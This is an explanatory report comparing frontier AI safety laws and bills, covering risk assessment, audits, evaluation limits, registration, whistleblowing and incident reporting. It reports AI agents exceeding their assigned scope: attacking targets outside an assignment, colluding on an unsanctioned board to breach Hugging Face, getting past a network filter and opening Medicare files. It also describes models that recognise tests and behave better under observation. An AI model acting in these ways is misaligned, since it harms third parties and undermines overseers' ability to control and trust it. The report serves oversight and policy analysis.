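A law can require AI developers to write and follow a safety plan, or to reduce the risk of their models to a level that someone else has set. American states have so far required only the plan. The European Union requires both a plan and a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable, while the FRONTIER Act would hold the largest companies to a federal benchmark. All of them include some version of the four initial standards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023.

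### The four standards of 2023

Developers start with a risk assessment, which covers what dangerous things the model can do and how well people can control it. To find dangerous capabilities, testers choose a behavior they don't want, such as designing a biochemical weapon or talking someone into a crime, and try hard to get the model to produce it. Anderljung and colleagues wanted this testing done during training as well as straight after it. A training run can take several months, and developers commonly save copies of the partly trained model, so testers can catch a dangerous skill before training ends.

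Controllability is the extent to which a model reliably does what its developer or user intends. Tests for it range from checking whether the model invents facts to checking whether it can deceive its testers. The UK AI Security Institute's work on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why controllability needs to be measured separately from capability. The institute ran a pre-release version in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that others rely on, against targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026). A test of capability alone would have shown that the model could carry out the attack, but not that it did so without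 being asked.

The assessment must also consider conditions outside the model. Anderljung and colleagues would call a capability dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm over what people could do without it. If anyone can find the instructions for a weapon in a library, a chatbot that repeats them adds little risk. The same model also becomes less dangerous as hospitals and software companies get better at protecting themselves. This approach is sensible, but it requires developers to judge what information is already available, what criminals can do and how well hospitals are protected, and they may know no more about these things than anyone else.

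Companies have an interest in good results, so the next standard is to have outside experts audit the model before release. These experts need skill, realistic access to the model, and enough time and money, since a shallow audit can create false confidence. In a survey of 51 experts cited in the 2023 paper, 98 percent agreed that leading laboratories should commission outside audits and adversarial testing.

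The results should then determine how the company may release the model, if at all. The paper sketches four risk categories.

| Assessed risk | What the developer may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk, even allowing for later enhancements | Release without extra frontier restrictions; other AI rules still apply | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones |
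| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Release with close monitoring and limits on giving the weights to high-risk parties; possible move to the lowest category after about 12 months | An assistant that synthesizes scientific literature at a human level but has no new insights |
| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | Release with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning and banned applications | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could, without safeguards, predict pathogens that escape them |
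| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce with enough confidence | No release; secure the weights and consider deleting the model | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture on its own |

OpenAI's handling of Astra in September 2026 fits the category with some safe uses. Astra was the first model the company classed as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own framework, and it limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Safety in that category depends on the safeguards, but the same 2023 paper argued that users keep finding ways around them. It recommended that developers test the safeguards rigorously but did not quantify "sufficiently high confidence," so two honest companies could place the same model in different categories.

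Developers should keep monitoring a model after release, when customers may bring out abilities that the original tests missed. Anderljung and colleagues suggested repeating a lighter version of the assessment every three months or so, and before any large update. If the model's category changes, its safeguards should change promptly, and the developer should be able to withdraw it at short notice. The need to be able to withdraw a model is a reason to keep its weights private until releasing them looks safe.

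The paper also lists stricter practices expected to develop later. One would cap a new model's training compute at some multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe, adjusted for better algorithms. If the multiple is four and the safe model took 10²⁶ operations, the next run could use up to 4 × 10²⁶, or only about 1.3 × 10²⁶ if algorithms had become three times as efficient in the meantime. None of the laws in force contains such a cap.

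### Principles or detailed rules

Lawmakers who accept all four standards still have to decide how specific to make them. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, illustrate the choice with an example from road traffic. A rule sets a limit of 70 miles per hour, while a principle requires people to drive at a reasonable speed. For AI, a principle might be that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and a rule might prescribe the exact protocol for testing them.

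Rules give companies certainty and are cheaper to enforce. But they go out of date, and a company can satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose, as Volkswagen did with cars that ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. Principles last longer and leave room for better methods. But they create uncertainty for companies and give officials a lot of discretion to decide, case by case, whether a company's conduct was good enough.

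Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, while regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers apply them. Meanwhile, governments should urgently build their own expertise. More of the requirements should become rules as good practices become established. The researchers would set some rules immediately, such as which categories of information a developer must report. To prevent misuse, they would have standards bodies set an objective, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and let companies choose the technique.

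Their case rests on seven assumptions, which they list so that others can dispute them. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing, and that many safety practices are immature. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent better practices, but that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. In their view, regulators have limited expertise and information, but can judge a company's practices more easily than they can prescribe them. The last assumption is that the companies concerned can cope with legal uncertainty. The authors accept that heavier rules might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong.

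Most of the listed assumptions have held up. The one about incentives is awkward because it supports both conclusions, as the paper acknowledges, since a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule. The claim that judging safety is easier than prescribing how to achieve it seems the weakest. A building inspector can judge an unfamiliar design because engineers know how loads behave, but an official who doesn't know how to make a model safe will often be unable to tell whether a company has succeeded, however good its paperwork is. The assumption that developers can bear uncertainty fits a handful of firms worth billions, but it fits the field less well as training gets cheaper and smaller companies cross a fixed compute threshold.

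Other industries haven't always moved in the direction the paper recommends. American nuclear regulators began with concrete rules and moved toward principles later. But they had in-house experts to write those rules, and most AI regulators do not yet have such experts.

### The European Code, step by step

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models, in broad terms, to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The details are in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

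That chapter takes a developer through a cycle:

1. The company writes a safety and security framework, which it must finish within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the threshold. The framework defines risk tiers, chiefly by what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached.
2. It identifies the risks to examine. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation are always on the list, and the company has to look for others.
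3. It analyzes each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how a capability could lead to harm, and estimating how probable and how severe the harm would be. Testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities and guard against deliberate underperformance.
4. It compares the results with its tiers, leaves a safety margin for errors in the tests and safeguards, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
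5. If the risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards, restricts the model or holds it back, and then repeats the analysis.
6. It secures the weights against a stated set of attackers, including its own insiders.
7. It gives the Commission a report on the model with the test results and its reasons for going ahead.
8. It keeps watching after release, reviews the framework at least once a year, and updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

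The Code includes all four of the 2023 standards, in roughly their original order. It also comes close to what Schuett and colleagues proposed, since it sets an objective, lets the company choose much of the method, and allows a regulator to question the result. The company writes the criteria for "acceptable," so the Code's strength depends on whether the Commission is willing to reject them. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell.

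### Keeping a promise and reaching a standard

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, tests for them, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its weights and decides whether to release a model. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance.

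These requirements bind the company to its own document. SB 53 doesn't specify how capable a model must be before its release is prohibited, or how well a safeguard must work. Suppose one developer promises to ask each new model 50 questions about pathogens, does so, and releases the model regardless of the answers. Another promises never to release a model that outside testers can jailbreak, then releases one after they find a single obscure flaw. Only the second developer has broken the law, although it was more careful. Developers therefore have an incentive to make modest promises, and good lawyers will advise them to do so.

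Requiring developers to publish a safety policy and follow it is still useful. Before such laws, a company could announce a policy and quietly ignore it. Publication also lets researchers, customers and journalists compare companies' plans, and the approach suits a legislature that doesn't know what level of safety to require. New York's legislature tried to go further with the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, which would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated when she signed it removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

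The FRONTIER Act contains both kinds of duty and assigns them by the developer's size. Under the bill's July text, a large developer would have to write, publish and comply with a framework, and hire an outside auditor each year to report whether it has "substantially complied." A very large developer would also need a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and its safeguards are adequate. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the two tasks to grading an essay. A professor can see at a glance whether a student has answered the question, but judging whether the argument is sound takes real work.

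Unlike SB 53, the bill would also require the new Under Secretary of Commerce to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for every framework. The regulations would be due within 180 days of enactment and reviewed at least once a year. Developers' frameworks would be due a year after enactment, leaving developers about six months to adapt. The regulations must address each topic on the bill's list, from risk thresholds to internal governance, but the bill doesn't specify how detailed the requirements may be. The Under Secretary could require a framework to include a threshold for biological weapons, or could try to prescribe the threshold itself.

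The narrower reading is probably safer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow," and the bill refers to the risk thresholds "utilized by such developer," which suggests that the company chooses them. On the broader reading, the annual review would be the natural place to turn principles into rules. King would keep technical standards out of the statute because today's criteria may soon be wrong and the model may even stop being the right thing to regulate. That is a good argument against writing a test protocol into an act of Congress, but a much weaker one against regulations that an agency can revise every year.

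### Do the benefits outweigh the catastrophe?

IVOs would judge adequacy against a benchmark that the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Written as a formula, a model passes if

B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. (The bill has no formula, but this is the usual way to combine probability with magnitude.)

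Take a hypothetical model with expected benefits of $20 billion a year. The catastrophe that worries its testers is a pandemic that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, a round number somewhat below the values that US agencies use, the loss is $10 trillion. The model then passes if the yearly probability is below

$20 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.002, or one in 500

If the probability of harm is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes comfortably, but if it is one in 250, the expected loss is $40 billion and the model fails. No existing test can distinguish between these two probabilities, so two experts who favor different figures can reach opposite verdicts from the same results, and neither could be shown to be wrong.

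The benefits are hardly easier to estimate than the risks. The bill's definition does not specify who must anticipate them. In practice, the developer would have the sales forecasts and customer data, and the IVO would provide the method. Each applicant for an IVO license proposes its own metrics, and the Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate. Forecast revenue would be the most readily available evidence, but it excludes what customers gain beyond the price they pay. It also does not account for harms such as lost jobs, which the definition of catastrophic risk excludes too.

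The choice of baseline may matter even more. The bill excludes from a model's risks any information that people could already get from a source other than a foundation model, but it does not exclude benefits that people already get from existing models. If last year's model provides $18 billion of the $20 billion in benefits, the new one adds only $2 billion, and the highest acceptable probability falls from one in 500 to one in 5,000. An IVO could choose either baseline, and its choice could decide the result.

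There is a reasonable case for weighing a model's benefits against its risks. A rule that tolerated no catastrophic risk would ban models that might help cure diseases, and Anderljung and colleagues wrote that deployment decisions should take account of benefits. Drug regulators routinely make this kind of judgment, but they have clinical trials that measure help and harm in the same group of patients. A frontier model's benefits go to users and shareholders, while the risk falls on everybody. A sufficiently profitable model could therefore be approved despite a danger that would disqualify a less profitable one.

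The alternative is a ceiling on risk. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, for example, a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbors' risk of accidental death. A ceiling wouldn't make p easier to estimate, but it would remove B, the number a company has most reason to inflate, from the argument.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill in *Fathom Applauds Introduction of the FRONTIER Act* for setting "one public standard" without fixing a testing method in law. But developers pick their own verifiers, as King explains, so if every verifier measures the standard differently, developers will in practice face different standards. The bill addresses this by allowing an IVO to lose its license if models it has verified fail the benchmark, but such failures would be hard to detect. If a verifier wrongly passes a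 model with a one percent yearly chance of catastrophe, there is about a 95 percent chance (0.99⁵) that nothing happens for five years and the verifier's record looks excellent.

### The limits of evaluations

Tiers, thresholds and benchmarks all depend on evidence about models, and most of that evidence comes from tests. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that testing methods were still at an early stage, and that better tests should, among other things, be objective, safe to run, and strongly indicative of real danger. Developers have many more tests now, but the newest models have made all three requirements harder to meet.

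AI models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Their results imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one of each, would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the human comparison group scored 92 percent.

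There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also remarked more often in its reasoning that it was probably in a test, and when the researchers varied this awareness, greater awareness led to fewer covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside the laboratory, as the low emissions of Volkswagen's cars did, although nobody designed the model to behave differently when tested.

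Models can also become too capable for existing tests to measure. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, before a correction in March lowered recent values by up to a fifth. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. If a framework required new safeguards at 40 hours, nobody could reliably use these tasks to check whether a model had reached that threshold.

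When a model fails an easy version of a dangerous task, the developer has good reason to think it can't do the hard version. Once a model passes the easy version, the developer can no longer argue this and has to show that its safeguards work, which is much harder. OpenAI reached this point in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*.

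A high test score may still overstate the danger. Götting and colleagues (2025), in *Virology Capabilities Test*, asked models and expert virologists difficult questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8 percent right, while the experts averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. However, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted real laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those who had AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The models also dated from mid-2025, so the result can't show that models released a year later would give novices little help.

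Tests can understate danger too. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach involved about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack, as METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this. Because the evaluation itself caused the damage, whether a test is safe to run can no longer be treated as a minor item on the list.

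Testing is still useful, and the Astra result from the UK institute is the sort of warning a regulator would want. But these limits mean that a clean result should carry less weight than a bad one, and that a law should not treat a passed test as proof of safety. The Code's safety margin is a reasonable response, but a company has to rely on the same imperfect tests to decide how large the margin should be.

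### The record of voluntary restraint

If regulators can't measure safety well, perhaps companies should be left to judge it, since they know their models best. Companies invented much of what the laws now require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels. Schuett and colleagues note that Anthropic based these on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anderljung and colleagues expected and welcomed this move from company practice to law. They wrote that voluntary standards often become the foundation for regulation, as in the EU's product safety system, where technical standards have filled in the details of the law since the 1980s.

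The best-known promise, Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, lasted about two and a half years. On February 24, 2026, the company adopted a rewritten policy without that pledge, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The reasoning has some merit, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the change means the pledge gave way to the competitive pressure it was meant to resist. OpenAI had written a similar exception into its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

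Companies' actions later in 2026 were more encouraging. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On September 20, an agent in another run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Anthropic had dropped its pledge but still paused its higher-risk training environments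 for several weeks that summer.

These companies have sometimes stopped for safety reasons. The shelved release is the strongest evidence for self-regulation, because the company withheld a model based on internal tests, before it had hurt anyone. The training pauses are weaker evidence, since they followed incidents that had already reached other people's computers. In every case the company decided when to stop, for how long, and what would count as fixed. The written policies were also a poor guide to what companies did, since Anthropic abandoned a promise to pause and then paused anyway.

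A framework law would not have preserved the original pledge. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. The law also enforces only the commitments in that framework, and Anthropic keeps its California framework separate from its voluntary policy, as it explained in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (December 2025). A company can therefore still make its most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy that the law doesn't enforce.

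## Registration, whistleblowing and incident reporting

Usually only the developer can see whether it is keeping its safety promises. Outsiders can read its published documents and test its released models, but they can't tell how much compute a training run used, what an unreleased model did in an internal test, or how many copies of that model are helping to build the next one.

The Hugging Face breach shows that tracing an AI incident to its source can depend on the developer's records. OpenAI's agents attacked from July 11 to 13, 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. Hugging Face knew that someone had got in, but OpenAI held the records that tied the intrusion to a test. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

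California's SB 53 mainly addresses this lack of visibility. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties in the statute, all of which involve disclosure: publishing a safety framework, posting a report with each new model, sending risk assessments to the state, and reporting critical safety incidents.

### Registration

A regulator first needs to know who is building frontier models. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the new Under Secretary of Commerce. The statement would give the company's names and addresses, three points of contact, and its owners. A privately held company would have to list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or did at any time in the previous five years, while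 a publicly traded one would list only owners of 50 percent or more. The company would renew the statement every year, or sooner if it transferred ownership of a model. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes this list as the first federal registry of frontier developers.

The registry would list companies rather than models. A developer would not have to state how many models it was training, how much compute they used or what it expected them to do, so officials could not use the registry to detect the start of a large training run. Developers below the large tier would not register, including a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, which would still owe incident reports to an official who might not know it existed. The filing requirement resembles a license, except that the registration clause gives the Under Secretary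 no grounds for refusing a complete statement.

The EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the compute threshold, or after the provider learns that it will, and requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. New York's amended law requires large developers to submit an ownership statement much like the federal one. California's SB 53 creates no registry, so each company determines for itself whether the law applies to it.

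### Transparency reports and information requests

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each model it releases, giving the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A company that already includes this information in a system card has complied. As a California State Assembly committee analysis noted, the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures.

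The FRONTIER Act's July text would require much the same information in machine-readable form. A developer could delay publication if a customer had a security reason for confidentiality, but would have to send the Under Secretary the report by the time the customer got the model. Neither law's list includes training compute, even though compute determines whether the law applies. Because no company has to publish its compute, a rival or researcher who suspects that a company has passed 10²⁶ operations without reporting can't check the suspicion against other companies' figures.

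Both texts let a company remove trade secrets and details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe the kind of material it removed and why. In California, it must keep the full version for five years. Under the FRONTIER Act, the full version would also have gone to the Under Secretary, who could judge whether the redactions were honest. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the public gets at most a summary of the report that the Commission receives on each model.

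For models used only inside the company, SB 53 relies on the periodic risk summaries described earlier, which large developers send confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer," according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The FRONTIER Act has a nearly identical clause, but the Under Secretary would have to agree to a different schedule. At the pace models improved in 2026, a company that chose to report once a year could use several generations of models internally between summaries.

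The company decides what to write in all these documents, whereas an information request lets officials ask their own questions. The European Commission can demand documents and further information from any provider of a general-purpose model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security take sworn testimony, subpoena documents and investigate abroad where the law allows. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. The office can ask for more detail if a report is vague, but the statute doesn't oblige the company to answer.

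### Protected disclosures by employees

Employees may know about problems that officials don't know to ask about. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms within days. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that an employer has broken the law, but much of what might worry an AI researcher, such as training a risky model with weak containment, may be legal.

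SB 53 prohibits companies from retaliating against a covered employee who reports either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

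The protection's weakness is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team qualifies, but a contractor who labels data does not, and neither does an engineer on another team who finds evidence of a danger in a log file. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer if she reports a violation, but not if she reports a danger that involves no violation.

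In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2, 2026, and the Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. In Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Obernolte sponsors and Lieu cosponsors, went to a House committee in May 2025 and has had no markup, according to Broadband Breakfast. Obernolte also introduced the FRONTIER Act, but the July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no whistleblower section.

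### What counts as an incident

Incident reporting is the most detailed of the channels, and small differences in wording decide what a government hears about. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
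- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

Because of the injury condition, SB 53 does not require a report if thieves copy a model's weights but nobody has been hurt yet, even if the model is the most capable in the world. A government would most want to know about the theft at this stage, before anyone has used the stolen model.

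The FRONTIER Act's July text uses the same four events but drops the injury condition from theft and loss of control. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* counts three of its four triggers as requiring no harm. The Act still doesn't define "loss of control." The Kill Switch Act defines the term as a model's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and gives examples such as disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting. Read literally, this definition could cover a lot of trivial misbehavior. The bill also covers unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage, well below the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion used elsewhere.

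The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Moran with a text dated June 23, has the widest definition. Developers would have to report behavior in which a model appears to evade oversight, resist shutdown or seek unauthorized access to other systems. They would also have to report dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, before anyone had used them, and near misses, meaning cases where serious harm was reasonably likely and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it, such as luck or a third party's conduct. None of the other texts compared here makes a near miss reportable in its own right.

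### When the clock starts, and what happens afterward

| Instrument | What counts | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer | On discovering the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for imminent risks | Official review; anonymized yearly report from January 2027 |
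| New York RAISE Act, as amended | A list modeled closely on California's | On learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office |
| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | No fixed point | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
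| EU Code of Practice | As in the Act, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | On becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm | Same as the Act | Follow-up reports; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | California's events, without the injury condition | On learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under Secretary of Commerce; law enforcement for imminent risks; state attorneys general who opt in | Official review; anonymized yearly report to Congress and the president from January 2028 |
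| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Wider than in July, according to Politico | Bill text not published | Bill text not published | Bill text not published | Bill text not published |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Outside testing: resisting shutdown, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | On becoming aware of the incident | 15 days | Homeland Security Department | Possible emergency order |
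| AI Incident Reporting Act | Evasion of oversight, weight theft, dangerous capabilities, near misses | On knowing or reasonably believing that it occurred | 7 days; sooner for imminent or ongoing risks | Commerce Department | Notice to congressional leaders, within 48 hours for imminent or ongoing risks |

The level of knowledge that triggers a reporting deadline matters as much as the number of days allowed. Under SB 53, a company that suspects an incident can keep investigating and argue that it has not yet "discovered" one. Under a "reasonable belief" standard, the deadline starts running earlier, when the evidence suggests an incident but doesn't yet prove it. None of the American texts specifies whose knowledge counts, so a company could try to count from the date its legal department saw the evidence, even if a junior engineer had seen it weeks earlier.

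The federal reporting deadline fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act's July text. A short deadline gives officials a chance to warn others or intervene, but it also means early reports will be incomplete. On July 20 OpenAI knew only that its agents were the likely source of the Hugging Face attack, and outside investigators didn't publish their account until August 26. California and the FRONTIER Act therefore let a developer amend its report, while the European Code requires a further report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

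Agencies that receive incident reports have few duties to act on them. California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it has no duty to investigate, warn anyone or reply to the developer. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would also have to review reports, though the emergency orders that might follow are a separate power. In November, House members set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond rapidly to incidents by drawing on its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence, according to Lau and colleagues. Members of Congress would probably not need this network if they already got the information they wanted through official channels.

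None of these texts requires the developer to tell the organization that its model attacked, though data-breach laws sometimes might.

### The Hugging Face breach under these definitions

The breach involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). They left the boundaries of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and reached test solutions in Hugging Face's production database. The reporting deadlines are easy to calculate if OpenAI learned enough on July 20 for them to start running, but it is harder to determine which rules would have applied.

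SB 53 was in force, but it probably did not require a report. There is no public sign of a death, an injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the only remaining ground for a report would be deception of the developer. The law excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit, but that exclusion might not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit exploitation, not deception of its own staff. Even then, the agents would have to have deceived OpenAI in order to subvert its controls, and unauthorized access alone would not be enough. Whether they did is arguable either way. If the breach did qualify, the report was due by August 4.

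New York's deadline would have been July 23, but its law does not take effect until 2027. Its definition is close to California's, so the answer would probably be just as uncertain under New York's law.

The result is clearer under the FRONTIER Act's July text, which would have required OpenAI to report the incident by July 23, the day the bill was introduced. Agents that leave an isolated test and break into another company's servers are hard to describe as under control, and the bill's exception for testing covers deception but not loss of control. The bill also asks companies to state whether an incident involved internal use, so its drafters evidently expected reports about unreleased models.

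Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, used the breach to argue for the bill, calling it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a release from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The FRONTIER Act would have brought the incident to the Under Secretary but not to the public, because developers would file their reports confidentially and the yearly report to Congress would be anonymous.

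The European Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the deadline would have been July 25. OpenAI has signed the Code, and the underlying duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2025. How the AI Act applies to the unreleased model is uncertain, as described earlier, but the Commission has a simpler argument for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe. OpenAI could still reply that the breach didn't cause the kind of serious harm the Act itself lists.

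Under the Kill Switch Act, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Hugging Face breach, because of the testing exclusion discussed earlier. Moran, who co-wrote that bill, put a narrower exclusion in his own, the AI Incident Reporting Act. It exempts behavior only if an evaluation designed to elicit it was the sole cause, the model is not in production deployment, and the behavior doesn't indicate what the model would do in deployment. It would be hard to show that the breach met any of these conditions. Without the exemption, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 27.

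OpenAI told the public on July 21, a day after it identified its agents and earlier than any of these rules would have required. A legal duty might still have produced a fuller warning, and it would also have applied to a company that preferred to stay silent.

### The Medicare files

OpenAI acted more slowly after one of its agents opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, on June 18. The company learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the event. It therefore took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out.

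Nothing public about the case suggests an injury, a billion dollars in damage or deception of the developer, so SB 53 would not have required a report. A European report would depend on whether the access was a serious cybersecurity breach and whether the Code covers an event in Australia with no obvious effect in Europe. If both are true, the report was due by September 5.

Whether OpenAI had to report the incident under the FRONTIER Act depends on the undefined phrase "loss of control." An agent that opens files without permission has arguably escaped control, but OpenAI could reply that the agent was following its instructions badly, which is an ordinary malfunction. If the incident was a loss of control, a report was due by September 3 at the latest. The AI Incident Reporting Act avoids this dispute because it explicitly covers attempts to gain unauthorized access to systems. It would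 have required a report by September 7 at the latest, assuming the Commerce Department had designated the model.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the incident wouldn't count if the agent was in a test. Otherwise, a health insurance system could well be a "high-stakes context," and the 15-day deadline would apply. OpenAI's September 10 notice would have met that deadline only if the company had learned of the access on or after August 26.

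None of these duties, however, would have required a report to the Australian government. Under the American texts, the report would have gone to the California, New York or federal government, and under the European ones, to Brussels. Australia would have depended on OpenAI or another government choosing to inform it.

### Testing, training and everything else

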